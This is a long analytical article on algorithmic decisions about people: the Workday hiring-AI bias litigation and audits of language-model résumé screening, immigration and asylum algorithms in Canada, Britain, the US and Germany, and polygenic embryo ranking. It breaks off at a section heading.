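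Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since it screens applicants who have already found the job themselves. That left the claims of disparate impact, which do not require proof of intent.

### The collective and the 1.1 billion rejections

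In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim in a nationwide collective. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and that the result either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. A "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match could qualify. Lin left the two sides to negotiate whether "fair" or "good" would too.

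The certification was preliminary, so Mobley needed only to make substantial allegations that the members had faced a common policy. Lin did not find that the policy existed or had harmed anyone.

The most quoted figure in the case came from Workday, which argued that the collective would be too large and stated that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" during the period. This gives little idea of how many people the software turned away, because the figure covers applications, and one person may have sent hundreds. It also includes rejections by human recruiters and by employers that never turned on the AI features. The District Court called it a rough estimate that did not reflect the limits of the collective.

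More than 15,000 people have joined. Joining is difficult because applicants usually cannot tell which employers used Workday's AI. Lin accepted that publishing Workday's customer list could hurt the company, and in the court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* she proposed that applicants themselves type in the names of employers.

### The rulings of 2026

The plaintiffs have since added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. HR Dive (2026) reports that they amended the complaint again in March, after an order from Lin. In the amended complaint, they alleged that the tools considered medical leave and gaps in employment, which could reveal that an applicant had been ill. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin let this disability claim and the California claims proceed in June. Workday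 runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the state's law can apply to its conduct there even when the applicant lives elsewhere. Lin dismissed a new claim by an Asian American plaintiff because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

Two other rulings may matter more. On June 1 the court decided that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company did not have to hand it over, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only employees can bring such claims, so the age case could still fail on that point after years of litigation. The government will probably not bring similar cases itself, because a presidential order of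 April 2025 told federal agencies to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective. She is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

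### Workday's defense

Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and each decides which features to enable and whom to reject. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, a second matching tool; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says it makes little sense to judge them as one system, because two different companies built them and trained them on different data.

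Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the vast majority of people who joined the collective. This may well be true, but the applicants could hardly have known, since neither the employers nor Workday told them.

Workday's best evidence is that, by its account, the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, something other than the AI probably explains most of their rejections, perhaps a crowded labor market, the employers' own recruiters or the applicants' résumés. But the comparison cannot show that the tools are fair. If a tool cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 4 percent to 2 percent, the applicant would lose about two offers in every 100 applications, which is too few to detect from a handful of people's recollections.

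Mobley's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each of his applications had the platform's average chance of an offer in 2024, about 7.6 percent, and the results were independent, only one applicant in about 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But that average includes both jobs that take many applicants and jobs that take one in several hundred. If the chance was 2 percent each time, about 13 percent of applicants would have the same record without any bias. Lin treated his record as enough to start a case, which seems right, but the record alone cannot show whether the software was biased.

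Settling the question would require comparing the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, and doing the same for race and disability. Workday's own tests are privileged. Workday says the data it handed over contains no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyze age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The expert could perhaps use graduation years as a proxy for age, as Lin suggested in 2025.

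A lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold, avoids this problem. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job seekers allege that the company compiles information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for each applicant's likely fit with the job. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like the companies that sell credit reports. If they are right, applicants could see their files and correct mistakes under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The plaintiffs do not need to prove that the scores disadvantage any group, only that Eightfold produced reports covered by the Act without following its rules. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses information provided by applicants and its customers.

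### Testing language models with matched résumés

Employers can now also ask a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to score a résumé. Outsiders can test these models without a court order. They submit pairs of similar résumés under different names and compare the responses, a method economists developed to test human recruiters. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). A distinctively Black name lowered an applicant's chance of hearing from the employer by about 2 percentage points.

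Early tests of AI screening often found bias in the same direction. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) used three language models to match more than 500 résumés to about as many job descriptions. The models favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of the comparisons and names associated with women in only 11 percent.

More recent results are less uniform:

- Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), writing in *PNAS Nexus*, had five leading models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men got lower scores than white men. At a given cutoff, this would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.
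- Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found little bias when they gave models a simple prompt with a warning against discrimination. Once they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent. These differences favored Black over white applicants and women over men.
- Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to recent ones. They found that the direction of the bias had reversed between generations of models. The models that favored white names also tended to favor male names.

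The reversal may reflect developers' efforts to train bias out of their models, though these audits do not establish the cause. The newer bias still harms rejected applicants, and American law protects white and male applicants too. The reversal also means that an audit goes out of date quickly, because a vendor that switches to a newer model could change which group its product disadvantages without altering anything else.

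Differences in study design probably explain some of the disagreement. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that a test's own effects can be as large as the demographic bias it is meant to measure. Karvonen and Marks's results fit this, since adding a few lines of background was enough to make a bias appear. Names are also an imperfect signal of race because they suggest social class as well. An employer would therefore learn more from testing its own prompt on its own postings than from any published average.

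The models may also rank résumés higher when they wrote them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the employer's model to write their résumés were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written ones. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Simple countermeasures cut the bias by more than half. Employers did not choose this criterion, which favors applicants who guess which chatbot the employer uses.

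### Where the software helps

Some experiments show that software can screen job applicants better than human recruiters. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), by the Columbia University economist Bo Cowgill, reports a field experiment with a résumé-screening model at a technology company. Candidates whom only the model had chosen were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both the model and the human screeners had chosen. Once hired, they were also more productive. The interviewers did not know who had selected whom. The model was more likely than the screeners to pick people without elite degrees or referrals.

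Cowgill's explanation is that human screeners are inconsistent and sometimes let an unconventional candidate through, so the model can learn from how those candidates did. If a company's recruiters never made such exceptions, its model would have no such examples, which is why Li, Raymond and Bergman built exploration into their score.

In the largest experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) worked with a recruitment company filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, together with a standardized test, and decided whom to hire.

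Per applicant, the AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more job starts and 17 percent more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results. Given the choice, 78 percent of applicants picked the AI. In the transcripts, the AI drew out more information relevant to hiring, perhaps because it covered the topics more consistently.

Job starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion, so the additional workers seem to have been about as likely to stay as the others. The company found more people it was willing to hire, with no sign that they were worse. This is good evidence for letting AI collect information about applicants, but not for letting it rank or reject them, because people made those decisions in every group. The jobs were also entry-level positions in one industry, where a structured conversation may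 be especially informative.

### How sorting turns into rejecting

Vendors advertise ranking software as both fast and fair. Workday's website stated that its product could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", where "dispositioning" means closing an application. It also advertised "equitable, AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". In court, Workday said that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" how likely applicants are to succeed. Lin pointed out that this conflicted with its advertising. A company may reasonably describe a product more cautiously to a judge than to a customer, but employers buy the product based on the advertising.

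The objectivity of such software is often overstated too. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), Elmira van den Broek, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman spent two years observing developers who were building a hiring model for a large international organization. The developers wanted to keep the hiring experts out of the process so that the model would rest on data alone, but they ended up relying on those experts' judgment.

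Bias audits, which New York City requires for some hiring tools, offer firmer reassurance. Auditors usually calculate an impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Eightfold's researchers used this measure in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which compared the company's own score with general-purpose language models on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957 with Eightfold's score and 0.809 with the best language model. Eightfold's score was also more accurate, ranking a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best language model.

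These results are useful, but Eightfold sells the product that performed best. An impact ratio also cannot show whether a score measures anything. A tool that ranked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample and would pass. Employers therefore also need evidence of construct validity, which a legally required audit that reports only ratios will not provide.

Workday maintains that its AI cannot reject anyone unless the employer takes some part. But a ranking can effectively reject applicants even if the employer sets no rejection rule. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the other 950 people are rejected because of their place in the list, and the recruiter's final say does not protect them. Lin recognized this when she held that software can take part in a decision without making the final rejection.

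The tools are now also used on people who did not apply for the job being filled. Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for candidates to fill new openings, so someone who applied before can get a second chance, or a second low ranking that they never hear about. When many employers buy the same product, the same weakness in a résumé can count against a person at all of them, a problem known as algorithmic monoculture.

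## Algorithms in visa, asylum and immigration decisions

Immigration authorities use algorithms to award points to skilled workers, sort applications by risk, summarize case files for officials, and decide where refugees should settle. A job applicant whom one employer's software ranks low can try another employer, but someone who wants to live in Britain can apply only to the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration. One bad criterion there therefore affects every applicant of the same kind.

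### Canada's published points

Since 2015, Canada has used a system called Express Entry to rank skilled workers who want permanent residence. Each candidate fills in an online profile and receives up to 1,200 points. Every few weeks the government invites the highest-scoring candidates to apply, and the lowest score among them is the cutoff for that round.

Under the rules in force in 2025, a single candidate got 110 points for being aged 20 to 29, 50 at 40, and none from 45 onward. A doctorate was worth 150 points and a bachelor's degree 120. A provincial nomination added 600, which practically guaranteed an invitation.

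The points system aims to predict roughly how well a newcomer will do in the Canadian economy, and some evidence supports the traits it scores. Bonikowska, Hou and Picot (2015), researchers at Canada's statistics agency, found that language skills and Canadian work experience best predicted immigrants' earnings in the first years, while education and youth mattered more later. But the points also reflect politics. Since 2023 the government has held separate rounds for groups it wants more of, and in 2025 it invited French speakers who scored more than 100 points below the cutoff for other candidates.

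The system disadvantages people over 45, who cannot change their age. But candidates can calculate their own scores, spot mistakes and work out whether learning French would help, which applicants sorted by risk usually cannot do.

### Britain's traffic lights

From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red. Nationality was one of the criteria, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities it considered risky. Officials examined red applications longer and more skeptically, and refused them far more often. Foxglove, a legal non-profit, and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged the tool in court. In August 2020 the home secretary, Priti Patel, agreed to withdraw it. The Home Office promised a redesign but did not accept that the tool had been unlawful.

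Foxglove wrote in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) that the tool had a feedback loop, in which past discrimination reinforced future discrimination. Refusals counted as evidence that a nationality was risky. Applicants of that nationality then got more red ratings, which led to more refusals, and these went into the next assessment of risk.

An invented example shows how chance can start such a loop. Suppose that 500 people a year apply from each of many countries, and that officials refuse 10 percent of ordinary applications from every country. By chance alone, any one country's refusal rate will reach 12 percent in about one year out of 12. Suppose that this rate triggers a red rating, and that officials look harder at red applications and refuse 25 percent of them. The country will then stay red, although its applicants have not changed. Within ten years more than half of the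 countries would be red, and practically none would ever return to green.

The loop arises because a refusal is an official's decision rather than an applicant's behaviour. Whether visitors overstay their visas would be a better proxy for risk, and rates of overstaying may well differ by nationality. But the Home Office can observe overstaying only among people it admits. Like an employer that never learns how rejected candidates would have performed, it never learns how many of the people it refused would have gone home on time. To find out, it would have to admit some red-rated applicants at random, which ministers are unlikely to propose.

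Britain's Equality Act of 2010 lets ministers authorize officials to treat people differently by nationality in immigration matters. To rate people by nationality is to judge them by the real or supposed record of their compatriots, as the United States did with its quotas of 1924.

### Choosing whom to pursue

The Home Office also uses software on people already in the country. The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends which cases officials should take up next, including those of people facing removal. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it after a long freedom of information dispute. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that the tool's data included ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions, and that about 41,000 people were then subject to removal action.

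An official can accept one of IPIC's recommendations with a click, but must write an explanation to reject it. This makes accepting easier, especially for an official with many cases. The Home Office answered that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and that IPIC follows fixed rules, but fixed rules can contain a bad criterion as easily as a trained model can. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, still calls the tool "opaque".

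### Summaries of asylum interviews

Asylum officials have to judge whether a person would be in danger in their home country, mostly from what that person tells them in a long interview. The transcript can be 50 pages or longer. Since April 2026 all asylum caseworkers in Britain have had Asylum Case Summarisation, a tool that summarizes these transcripts. Since July 2025 they have also had Asylum Policy Search, a chat assistant that finds and summarizes the government's information about conditions in the claimant's country. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both tools use GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

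Neither tool scores or ranks anyone, but a summary determines what an official notices first. It can also leave out a detail on which the claim depends, such as an arrest that the claimant mentions only once.

The case for the tools rests on 2024 pilots described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Officials who used the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent. Officials who used the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. A sample of decisions showed no difference in quality. The pilots were small, the officials logged the data themselves, and the evaluation recommended continuous monitoring of any wider rollout.

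The finding about quality is more seriously limited because, during the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before an official saw it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested the effect of checked summaries, but officials now use summaries that hardly anyone checks.

Open Rights Group published its findings on October 12, 2026, after a six-month investigation based on parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. It reported that Home Office experts had checked just 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the experts checked 203 summaries, and 22 percent failed. They rechecked 56, and 30 failed again, which is 15 percent of the original sample.

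The 0.3 percent share of summaries that experts checked is an estimate. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, explains that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The figure of 70,000 assumes four months at an average caseload of 17,515 a month, but the minister responsible told Parliament that the tool became operational only on April 27. Three months at the same rate would give about 52,500 cases and a share of 0.4 percent, and some of those cases may have had no summary. Even if the tool wrote only 20,000 summaries, the experts would have checked about 1 percent of them.

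A sample of 203 is large enough to estimate the failure rate. If the experts chose the summaries at random, the true rate of first-stage failures is probably between 17 and 28 percent. But checking a sample protects only the people whose cases are in it. If the tool wrote 70,000 summaries and 15 percent were unfit, officials received about 10,000 unfit ones. Caseworkers can report problems to a special inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

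The rise from 9 to 22 percent does not prove that the tool got worse either, because the two tests used different standards. In the current test, according to the Home Office description that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if the experts consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or below for consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. The test is therefore weak at catching omissions, the errors a busy official is least likely to notice. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to measure them.

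The search tool gets even less scrutiny. EIN reports that Anna Turley, the minister for border security and asylum, confirmed in August that testing of it had stopped.

### The Home Office's answer

In April, Turley's predecessor, Alex Norris, told Parliament that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. In the same answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), he added that regular quality checks cover whether officials considered every document. The Home Office has declined to commission an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". It says it is preparing entries for the government's public register of algorithms "retrospectively".

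If officials do read every transcript in full, a bad summary does limited harm. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would otherwise have been spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. The objection is good but not conclusive, because officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and someone who already knows the outline of a case can probably read the transcript faster without skipping anything. The pilot did not measure how much of each transcript they read. Its summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which made doubtful statements hard to trace.

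Claimants could catch many of the mistakes, since they know what they said. But Turley confirmed that officials do not specifically tell them about the AI. Open Rights Group notes that claimants cannot see or correct the summaries, although they may correct the interview record. EIN reports that in March 2026 three barristers concluded that parts of this practice were probably unlawful, particularly the failure to tell applicants about the AI. Open Rights Group commissioned their opinion, which is a legal argument that a court might accept, not a ruling.

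The group also questions whether the tools save time overall. It calculates that monthly asylum decisions since April were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29 percent longer. The tools have therefore not produced a visible surge in decisions, but they may not have slowed the process either, because staffing and the mix of cases also affect the totals.

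Asylum decisions made without AI set a low standard. *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, by the independent inspector of borders and immigration (ICIBI), found that the Home Office had sacrificed routine quality checks to clear a backlog. Withdrawn claims made up 22 percent of all decisions since June 2022, and only one withdrawal had gone through formal quality assurance. Outcomes can also depend heavily on the judge. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had an 88 percent chance of success with one immigration judge and a 5 percent chance with another. A post on Verfassungsblog, a law blog, allows that AI could in principle reduce errors and unequal treatment. A tool that flagged inconsistent decisions might do that, but a summary of one person's interview gives an official no way to compare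 it with similar cases.

### Predicting good citizens in the United States

In January 2017 President Donald Trump ordered a screening process to evaluate how likely each applicant was to become "a positively contributing member of society". That summer Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that deports people, invited technology companies to discuss software that would make this prediction automatically, partly from social media.

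Nobody had defined what made an immigrant a "positive contributor", the quality to be predicted. The eugenicist Paul Popenoe's definition of feeble-mindedness had been just as vague. A developer would have needed records of past immigrants labeled as positive contributors or not, and any available label, such as income or arrests, would have been a poor proxy for that moral judgment. In November 2017, 54 computer scientists and other experts wrote to the government that no computational method could reliably assess such traits.

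The plan was also meant to identify future terrorists, who are extremely rare. Suppose ten million people apply for visas, ten of them are dangerous, and the software correctly classifies 99 percent of both the dangerous and the harmless. It would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 100,000 harmless people. Real software would do much worse, because it would have so few examples to learn from.

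ICE dropped the request for predictive software in May 2018 and decided to hire people to do the monitoring instead. The criterion was no clearer, but ICE no longer planned to have software apply it to everyone.

On December 5, 2025, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for residence and citizenship, announced a new vetting center. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, its purpose is to find terrorists, criminals and people who have committed fraud. It will review both pending and approved applications, using AI and information from police and intelligence agencies. Applications from countries the president has designated as of concern come first. Nationality therefore decides whose files the center examines most closely, and closer scrutiny will tend to find more problems, as it did in Britain.

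In *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* (2026), the law firm Cozen O'Connor goes further than these official statements, arguing that AI is driving up denials and demands for more evidence. It describes a USCIS program that labels uploaded documents and determines which ones officials see first. Immigration lawyers report demands for documents their clients had already submitted, as one would expect if the program had mislabeled them. USCIS has published no error rates.

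AI use could plausibly explain individual denials, but the evidence that it explains the general rise is only a correlation. The denial rate for one category of skilled-worker petition has climbed to nearly 40 percent, according to the firm, over a period when USCIS was expanding its use of AI. But an administration that wants less immigration can also raise denials by telling officials to be stricter, and weaker petitions would also raise them.

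Cozen O'Connor's best documented example hardly involves AI. Officials ran foreign students' names through an FBI database, where a match could reflect only a dismissed charge. More than 1,200 students lost their legal status through automated terminations, which the government reversed after lawsuits around the country. A simple database search was enough to cause this because officials attached a severe consequence to the result and did little to check it.

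### Germany's bill

Since 2017, Germany's federal migration office has used software that estimates where asylum seekers come from by analyzing a recording of their speech. In July 2026 the government approved a bill that would allow much more, and parliament was still debating it in late November. Köver and Biselli (2026), in *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, report that the bill covers visas and residence permits as well as asylum.

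The bill would allow authorities to use applicants' personal data to develop, train and test AI systems. With safeguards, this data could include their religion, political beliefs and sexual orientation. People often have to disclose these facts to explain why they fled. If an official doubts an applicant's statements or documents, software could compare them with personal information on the internet.

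Authorities could also search past cases for patterns. The explanatory notes to the bill give examples, such as whether officials reject people with certain characteristics especially often, or whether people with certain names typically come from a certain region. The government says it wants faster, more consistent and better decisions. An inspector could use the answer to the first question to discover that officials were treating a group unfairly, but an authority that used it to decide which new applications deserved suspicion would recreate the British feedback loop. The EU's AI Act classifies many migration systems as high-risk, but that classification alone does not determine how an authority will use such a pattern.

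### Matching refugees with places

Algorithms can also help people whom a country has already decided to admit. Resettlement agencies decide where to send each refugee family, and the location strongly affects whether its members find work. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018), Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues proposed an algorithm for choosing the location. They trained models on past records to predict a refugee's chance of employment in each location from characteristics such as age, education and country of origin. They then combined the predictions for each family and searched for the assignment with the best overall result, subject to the number of places available.

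Suppose one refugee has a 50 percent chance of finding work in Denver and 30 percent in Dallas, another has 40 percent in Denver and 35 percent in Dallas, and each city has one place. Sending the first to Denver and the second to Dallas gives an expected 0.85 jobs, while the reverse gives 0.70. Nobody has to be turned away to get this gain. But the assignment with the higher total sends the second refugee to the city where they are less likely to find work.

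Bansak and colleagues tested the method on refugees whose employment outcomes they already knew. They predicted that it would have raised employment soon after arrival from about 34 to 48 percent in the United States, and employment in the third year from about 15 to 26 percent in Switzerland. In 2018 the American resettlement agency HIAS began using a similar program, named Annie MOORE after the first immigrant to pass through Ellis Island. Its developers, Ahani and colleagues, estimated in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (2021) that it could raise employment by 22 to 38 percent. HIAS staff can change the program's suggestions.

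These gains are all predictions from past records. The actual gains could be smaller if the job market changes, or if many similar refugees arrive in one city and compete for the same work. In 2018 the Swiss authorities announced a pilot to compare algorithmic placement with the usual procedure, which is the right way to measure the effect. The American program has had few people to place since January 2025, when the government suspended most refugee admissions.

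Early employment is also a narrow proxy for a good life, and a family might prefer to live near friends even if the job market there is worse. Even so, this is the most defensible use of an algorithm in immigration. The alternative is often little better than chance, the people affected share in the benefit, and a family that is placed badly misses some opportunities but is not sent back to danger.

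### People without a vote

Governments set the criteria in these systems, and most of these criteria serve the receiving country, which is entitled to decide whom it admits. Officials justify the systems mainly by pointing to efficiency, security and the human who makes the final decision. Applicants can do little to check these claims. EIN's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* describes how the Home Office has often cited national security when refusing requests for information. Outsiders do not know whether Cerberus, a border program meant to identify threats, uses fixed rules or machine learning.

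The British systems have also spread to new tasks. Chiusi lists software that the Home Office uses or is testing to estimate the ages of asylum seekers, search the phones of people who arrive irregularly, and give marriages a red or green light to flag possible shams. Each task may have a reasonable purpose, but a person assessed by several systems could have trouble finding out which one caused a refusal.

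When Singapore's government favored graduate mothers, resentful voters helped end the policy within about a year. People applying for visas from abroad cannot vote in the country deciding their case, and neither can most asylum seekers. Many also cannot appeal. Britain generally gives refused visitors no right of appeal, so they must pay for a new application or a much more expensive court case. American courts almost never review a consul's visa refusal. Asylum claimants in Britain can usually appeal, but they can hardly dispute a summary they do not know exists.

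Such people depend on citizens and organizations inside the country to object for them. The streaming tool was used for about five years before two British groups forced the Home Office to withdraw it. Because the withdrawal came before a judgment, no court decided whether the tool had been lawful.

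## Ranking embryos by genetic score

Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have more embryos than they need, so someone has to choose which one to transfer to the womb. Clinics have long preferred the embryos that look healthiest under a microscope. Several American companies now also sell parents a genetic ranking of their embryos by disease risk, and some rank them by height or expected IQ. Unlike immigration rules, these rankings influence who is born, and Galton hoped to influence the same thing. The parents make the choice, and no official can overrule them.

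### From one gene to thousands

Embryo testing began around 1990 with rare diseases that have a single genetic cause. Sickle cell anemia, for example, results from a specific mutation in the HBB gene, as Porneso explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026). Clinics offer such tests to couples at high risk of having an affected child, and the tests predict these diseases well, according to Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-P*.

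Height, IQ and most common illnesses depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds these effects up. To build one, researchers collect DNA and measurements of the trait from hundreds of thousands of adults. For each variant, they count how many copies each person carries (0, 1 or 2) and estimate how much the trait changes, on average, with each extra copy. People tend to inherit neighboring variants together, so software then adjusts the estimates to avoid counting the same effect twice. It also shrinks estimates that are probably noise.

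To score an embryo, a laboratory removes a few cells when the embryo is about five days old and reads their DNA. Software then multiplies the number of copies of each genetic variant by its estimated effect and adds up the results. If three variants had effects of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, an embryo with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score 0.03.

Machine learning is mostly used before this last step. Herasight, an American company that ranks embryos by IQ, trained a neural network to fill in missing test results for volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database, which gave the company more data to learn from. Nucleus Genomics, a New York startup, uses machine learning in the Vitruvian models it presented in September 2026. It had announced an AI research arm and nine disease models a year earlier, according to Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess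 disease risk in embryos* (2025). But calling the finished score AI may make it sound more powerful than it is, because, as *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* points out, the score is "really just a weighted sum or very close to it".

Most such scores predict little. The same article cites an analysis of 813 traits in which the average score explained 1.6 percent of the differences between people, while age, sex and ancestry together explained 7.5 percent. Scores for height and IQ explain much more than that average.

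### Software that grades pictures of embryos

Some clinics use another kind of AI, which examines images of embryos as they grow in the incubator and estimates each one's chance of leading to a pregnancy. It does not analyse DNA or predict what sort of person the embryo would become. Its predictions are also easy to check, because a clinic learns within weeks whether a patient is pregnant.

Peter Illingworth and colleagues (2024) tested one such program in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*. They randomly assigned 1,066 patients in Australia and Europe to have their embryo chosen by the software or by embryologists using standard visual grading. The clinical pregnancy rate was 46.5 percent with the software and 48.2 percent with the embryologists. The trial was designed to show that the software was at most 5 percentage points worse, but it could not, because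 the plausible range ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better. The software was faster, taking about 21 seconds per patient instead of three and a half minutes.

Nobody has run a comparable trial of selection for IQ. Such a trial would have to follow the children for many years, and companies are already selling the rankings.

### How many IQ points

The average gain from choosing the embryo with the highest IQ score can still be calculated. Suppose a couple has n embryos. The gain over picking one of them at random is roughly:

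- gain = E(n) × r × 15 ÷ √2

E(n) is the average of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The correlation between the score and IQ is r, and the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. If r is 0.4, each standard deviation of the score corresponds to 0.4 × 15, or 6, IQ points.

The √2 is there because embryos from the same couple resemble each other. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, which produces only about half the genetic variance of the whole population. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so scores within a family spread about 0.71 times as widely as scores across the population.

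| Embryos | E(n) | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 10.6 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. At a correlation of 0.4, going from two embryos to ten adds about 4 points, and so does going from ten to a hundred. Better prediction would help more, but its benefit is also limited. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an early cost-benefit analysis, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos using scores built from common variants could gain at most 9 points.

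These are averages over many families, and any one couple could easily be disappointed. Siblings' IQs correlate at roughly 0.5, so if r is 0.4, the sibling with the higher genetic score will have the higher IQ in only about 63 percent of pairs.

### What lowers the gain

The r in the formula has to be the correlation within families, which is usually lower than the correlation among strangers. Among strangers, a score can reflect more than the effects of a person's own genes. Parents who carry variants associated with education may also have more books at home, and some variants are more common in groups that have been better off. These background differences don't help to choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same home. Researchers therefore test the scores on siblings, whose genetic differences come from the random shuffling of their parents' genes.

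Herasight did this with 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank. Its score correlated 0.41 with a short reasoning test in the population and 0.36 within families, so it kept most of its accuracy. The company then corrected for the imprecision of the test, which had only 13 questions, and this raised the correlation within families to 0.46. The correction is fair in principle, because parents care about a child's ability, not luck on the day of a test. But it raises the predicted gain by more than a quarter, and it assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to the genes. In a second sample, of American children who had taken ten different tests, the corrected correlation was 0.41.

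The data behind these scores come mostly from people of European ancestry. Among the American children, Herasight's score was about 89 percent as strong in Hispanic children as in those of European ancestry, 66 percent as strong in African Americans and 59 percent as strong in East Asians, though there were only 136 East Asian children. If r is 0.4 for Europeans, the expected gain from choosing among five embryos would be 4.9 points for a couple of European ancestry and about 3.3 for an African American couple.

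Many embryos also fail to become babies. Suppose a couple transfers embryos one at a time, from the highest score down, until one leads to a birth, and each transfer has a 50 percent chance of success whatever the embryo's score. With r at 0.4, their child's average gain is about 2.8 points from five embryos instead of 4.9, and about 4.7 from ten instead of 6.5. The African American couple's gain would be less than 2 points. Older patients often have fewer than five usable embryos.

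Parents who care about several traits have to trade them off. If a couple gave equal weight to IQ and an unrelated health score and chose the best of five embryos, the gain would be about 3.5 IQ points, even if every transfer succeeded.

### What the companies claim

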